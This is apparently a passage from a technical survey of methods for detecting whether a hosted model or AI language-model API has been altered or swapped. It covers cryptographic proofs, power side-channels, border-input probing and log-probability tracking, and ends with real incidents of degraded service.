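Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor of such systems, measured throughput losses of 1% to 3% for well-configured language models and 30% to 40% with standard software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two language models on an older GPU. An image classifier could lose a different share. Much of the overhead on a single GPU is a fixed delay of about 12 millionths of a second for each command, which matters more when the commands are short. The guarantee also depends on physical security. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that attestation can fail against someone with physical access to the server, which the host has.

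Before uploading the model, the owner computes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. With each answer, the host sends a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from running those weights on that input. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the host or the maker of the host's chips.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but making one takes about 22 seconds for the small language model GPT-2 and close to 15 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Each proof covers one computation, so the host would have to make one for every answer that needs this assurance. They suggest committing to the computations as they happen and proving only a random selection later. The systems they measured first convert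 the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic. This may change some of its labels, so the owner would have to test the converted version and commit to it.

**A physical measurement.** A chip's power use depends on the numbers it processes, so changing the parameters changes the pattern of power use even if the label stays the same. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, used this to check small networks on a microcontroller:

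1. Run the trusted model 500 times on one fixed input and record the power use each time.
2. Filter out the noise, choose one recording as a template, and calculate how closely each of the others correlates with it.
3. Later, run the deployed model on the same input five times and correlate those recordings with the template.
4. Use a statistical test to decide whether the new correlations differ from the trusted ones.

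With five runs per check, the method detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of intact ones. In a separate test on one network, it detected changes as small as a single bit. It might even detect reordered neurons, because the chip would process the same numbers in a different order, but the experiments didn't cover this.

Paul and Zuzak set the test's threshold so that an intact model should almost never trigger an alarm. But when they used three runs per check instead of five, between 26% and 77% of intact models triggered one. 400 checks without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.75%, by the 3/n rule.

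The verifier needs physical access to the device and has to repeat the 500 trusted recordings for every device and after every authorised update. Paul and Zuzak note that cloud customers can't currently use the method because cloud platforms don't give them the power recordings. A failing component or a change in the environment can also alter power use and cause a mismatch.

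## Applying the check to language models behind an API

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. This is the same operation as classifying an image, with the prompt as the input and the tokens as the classes. A prompt whose two highest-scoring tokens nearly tie is therefore a fragile sample, like an image whose top two classes nearly tie.

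The main difference is that the host usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. As T falls, the top token gets more of the probability, and at T = 0 the host takes the token with the highest score. At ordinary temperatures an intact model can answer the same prompt in several ways, so one unexpected token doesn't count as a flip. The verifier has to compare the set or distribution of tokens that a prompt produces before and after the suspected tampering.

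Prompts also consist of whole tokens, so a verifier can't move one towards the boundary in tiny steps, as it could by adjusting the brightness of an image's pixels. Without the model's parameters, the verifier has to try many prompts and keep those for which the model's most likely outputs are nearly tied. None of the methods below embeds anything in the model.

The verifier is often a customer who never had a copy of the model and so records the first answers from the service itself. The customer can detect a later change by comparing new answers with those, but can't use them to establish that the host was running the advertised model at the start.

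### Searching for ties with queries alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call a prompt a border input if two or more tokens share the highest score. Their method, B3IT, finds and uses such prompts as follows:

1. List many very short prompts, ideally of one token each to keep costs down.
2. Send each prompt three times at the lowest temperature the host allows, and look at the first token of each answer.
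3. Keep the prompts that produce more than one token. The experiments used five.
4. Send each of these 50 more times and record the tokens that come back.
5. Later, send the same prompts again and compare the two sets of tokens. If either set contains a token that the other lacks, report a change.

If two tokens are equally likely, two queries return both tokens half the time and three queries do so three-quarters of the time. With either two or three queries per prompt, the verifier needs 4/f queries on average to find one border input, where f is the share of prompts that are border inputs. That is 400 queries if f is 1%. If the verifier stops querying a prompt as soon as a second token appears, a limit of three queries per prompt takes slightly fewer queries overall than a limit of two, and a limit of four is better only if f exceeds 75%.

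Rounding makes exact ties between scores far more likely than they would be between real numbers. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, two scores between 16 and 32 are either equal or at least 0.125 apart. Chauvin and his co-authors also point to small variations between runs. These matter a great deal at T = 0, because a host that computed identical scores every time and always broke ties the same way would always return the same token.

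### Why a low temperature helps

The theorem behind the method concerns small changes to the parameters. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the score of token i moves as the parameters start to change in some direction. The signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can detect the change, is then given by

SNR² = Var(δ) / T²

where the variance weights each token by its probability. (The paper writes the same quantity with matrices.) For a change of size ε, the number of answers the verifier needs is roughly proportional to 1/(ε² SNR²).

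Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest score. As T falls to zero:

- if k = 1, SNR² → 0;
- if k ≥ 2, SNR² → ∞, except for changes that move all the tied scores at the same rate.

When a single token is most likely, its probability approaches 1 so quickly as T goes to zero that the variance shrinks much faster than T². If several tokens tie for most likely, their probabilities stay equal, so the variance approaches a fixed value while the divisor, T², goes to zero.

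Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, "A" and "B", and tampering raises the score of "A" by 0.02. Before tampering, the two scores are tied on one prompt, and "A" leads by 1 on another.

| Prompt | Temperature | "A" before | "A" after | SNR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% | 0.25 |
| Tied | 0.01 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 2,500 |
| "A" leads by 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% | 0.20 |
| "A" leads by 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | Almost 0 |

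To detect the change on the tied prompt with false alarm and miss rates of 5%, a verifier would need about 108,000 answers at a temperature of 1, but fewer than 20 at 0.01. On the other prompt, lowering the temperature makes detection practically impossible.

A near-tie behaves like a tie only while the gap is small compared with the temperature. If two scores start 0.02 apart, SNR² peaks at a temperature of about 0.008 and falls to zero as the temperature drops further. A verifier who can't find exact ties may therefore do better with a temperature slightly above zero.

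### Setting the alarm

Comparing sets of tokens, as in step 5, causes many false alarms if the verifier sends each prompt only a few times. Suppose an intact model has a two-way tie on each of five prompts. If the verifier sends each prompt three times, a given prompt returns the same token every time in 25% of cases, so at least one of the five appears to have lost a token in 76% of checks. The verifier needs to send each prompt ten times to reduce this to about 1%.

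Chauvin and colleagues also used three queries per prompt in their experiments, but instead of comparing sets, they computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's recorded share and its new share. If two tokens each have a recorded share of 50%, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. They averaged the distance over the five prompts.

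If tampering breaks all five ties, the average is 0.5. On an intact model, the average reaches 0.5 only if every prompt returns three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. With a threshold of 0.5, averaging therefore removes nearly all false alarms, but the verifier will often miss tampering that breaks only some of the ties.

### Results on altered models

The researchers tested B3IT on TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). TinyChange produces variants of a language model by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding noise, in steps from barely altered to ruined. The fine-tuning examples are ordinary conversations with GPT-4, chosen because training on them changes a model's behaviour very little.

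The B3IT experiments used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning ranged from 1 to 4,096 steps, and pruning removed between about one in a million weights and all of them. For each model, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts were border inputs. OLMo 2 began every answer with the same token, so the experiments used its second token instead.

The measure of performance was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test on an altered model gives a higher distance than a test on the intact one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. B3IT scored 0.9 on average, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. MET, the best earlier method that uses only text, scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The claim that B3IT costs one-thirtieth as much is based on that comparison. After a single step of fine-tuning,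 the smallest change on that scale, B3IT still scored 0.87.

The false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold matters a great deal when checks run 8,760 times a year, but an AUC of 0.9 gives neither that rate nor the detection rate.

### Results on live services

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. The endpoints covered 78 models and 34 providers. They chose from the cheapest endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, so the sample excludes the most expensive models. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 91.

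The method failed on the other 29 endpoints. Two of them served OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock, which hid the reasoning the models produced before answering, so the first token wasn't visible. On the other 27, the search found no ties. This can depend on the host as well as the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 157 border inputs when DeepInfra hosted it, but none in 2,000 prompts when DeepSeek did. Most likely, some hosts compute more repeatably than others or handle T = 0 differently. Raising the temperature a little produces border inputs on more endpoints, though these inputs are less sensitive.

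Different hosts of the same model also shared surprisingly few border inputs. If a prompt was a border input on one host, the odds that it was one on another were only 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. For example, if 1% of prompts are border inputs on the second host, a border input from the first has about a 2.4% chance of being one there too. Border inputs seem to depend heavily on the host's setup as well as on the model's parameters, so a verifier can't record them on one host and use them to check another.

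For continuous monitoring, the researchers used an earlier set of 93 endpoints and found border inputs on 53. They checked those 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. A public changelog confirms one of the changes. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Another entry in that changelog may explain two more changes on other hosts, and the remaining five have no known cause. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

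### If the host returns probabilities

A verifier who can see probabilities doesn't need a tie, because almost any change to the parameters shifts them. The 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. The numbers vary a little from query to query, so the test works with averages:

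1. Send the prompt ten times in each of two periods.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two periods many times, and count how often chance alone gives a difference at least as large.

On the first version of TinyChange, which contains 290 variants of five models, this method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning removed as little as one weight in 1,024, whereas MET reached that level only when half the weights were removed. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, was much harder to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the parameters about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

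The paper puts the cost at $0.14 a year, a thousandth of MET's. That pays for one query an hour, so a full set of ten queries takes ten hours to collect. Running all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, not far below B3IT's $2.20.

The larger drawback is availability, since only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Hosts can also block such cheap queries by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

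The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so the evidence for the 37 changes is purely statistical.

### If the owner can see inside the model

An owner who has the model's parameters can design prompts instead of searching for them. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a prompt to make the values entering the model's last layer as large as possible. Steep-boundary samples for image classifiers use the same idea. The owner records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt, and the verifier raises an alarm if the service returns a first token outside that list.

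With one prompt, the check detected between 43% and 100% of altered models, depending on the model and the type of tampering. With five, it detected at least 99.2%. It raised no false alarms when the host sampled from at most 50 tokens. When the host allowed 100, the reported false-alarm rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The 2.8% figure is doubtful because, under the paper's rule, an alarm on any one prompt is enough, so adding prompts can't lower the rate.

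Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, look for prompts that maximise

‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and ∇H is its gradient with respect to the parameters. The first term favours prompts whose entropy changes quickly under tampering. The second favours prompts that the intact model answers predictably, which reduces false alarms.

This measure rejects the prompts that B3IT looks for. When two tokens tie and the rest are negligible, entropy is at its peak, so its gradient is zero. Both approaches can work because they suit different settings. RESF is meant for ordinary temperatures, where a tie would make even an intact model's answers erratic. Its measure is also only a lower bound on sensitivity, so a prompt it rejects may still be sensitive.

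The RESF test also tries to distinguish tampering from a change of temperature. Suppose the intact model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them, giving about 78%, 20% and 2%, but no change of temperature can put "Sure" ahead of "Yes". The verifier sends each prompt up to 100 times, fits the temperature that best matches the answers, and raises an alarm if the fit is poor or if a token outside the recorded list turns up too early. With five prompts, the test detected at least 96% of altered models, with false alarms in at most 0.54% of tests.

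| Method | Needed to prepare the check | Needed from the host | Queries per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3IT | Queries | First token | 15 |
| Log-probability tracking | Queries | Log-probabilities of the first token | 10 |
| ESF | Parameters | First token | 5 |
| RESF | Parameters | First token, many times over | Up to 500 |

Designed prompts tend to be gibberish, which a dishonest host could filter out. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged about 20 for ordinary text and 5.6 million for ESF prompts. Forcing the prompts to stay more natural lowered their perplexity to 66 but reduced detection with five prompts to 93% in that test. Hu and colleagues instead hide pieces of each prompt inside ordinary text, which lowers the perplexity to 32. B3IT's one-token prompts aren't gibberish, but a host could easily notice a customer who keeps sending them.

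Two later papers address related problems. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint for auditing APIs, and *DistDNA* (2026) covers fingerprinting models whose outputs are sampled.

### Changed answers without tampering

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems entirely to these faults, so this was not tampering as defined here.

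The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests starting on August 5. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second fault caused some models to occasionally produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

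The third bug is the closest to a broken tie. Anthropic's models computed next-token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits, and the most likely token sometimes differed between the two. The top token could then drop out of consideration. While fixing this, engineers removed an older workaround, which exposed another bug, this one in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A verifier comparing first tokens could have seen the same symptoms that tampering causes.

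Customers would still have wanted to know about the fault. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. A cheap daily check might have detected the problem sooner, but it could also have missed it. If 16% of queries go to a faulty server, the total variation distance rises by at most 0.16, well short of the 0.5 threshold that Chauvin and colleagues used. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server as the first, so one verifier might have seen the fault constantly and another not at all.

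The host can also change the instructions it adds before each user's prompt. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update changed the instructions for the chatbot Grok on X. A check sent through the same service could detect such a change, but couldn't distinguish it from a change to the model's parameters.

A product can also get worse when the model behind it has not changed. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about its quality. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three changes to the product built around the model caused the problems and did not affect the API or the model's weights. A verifier who queried the API directly would therefore have found nothing wrong.
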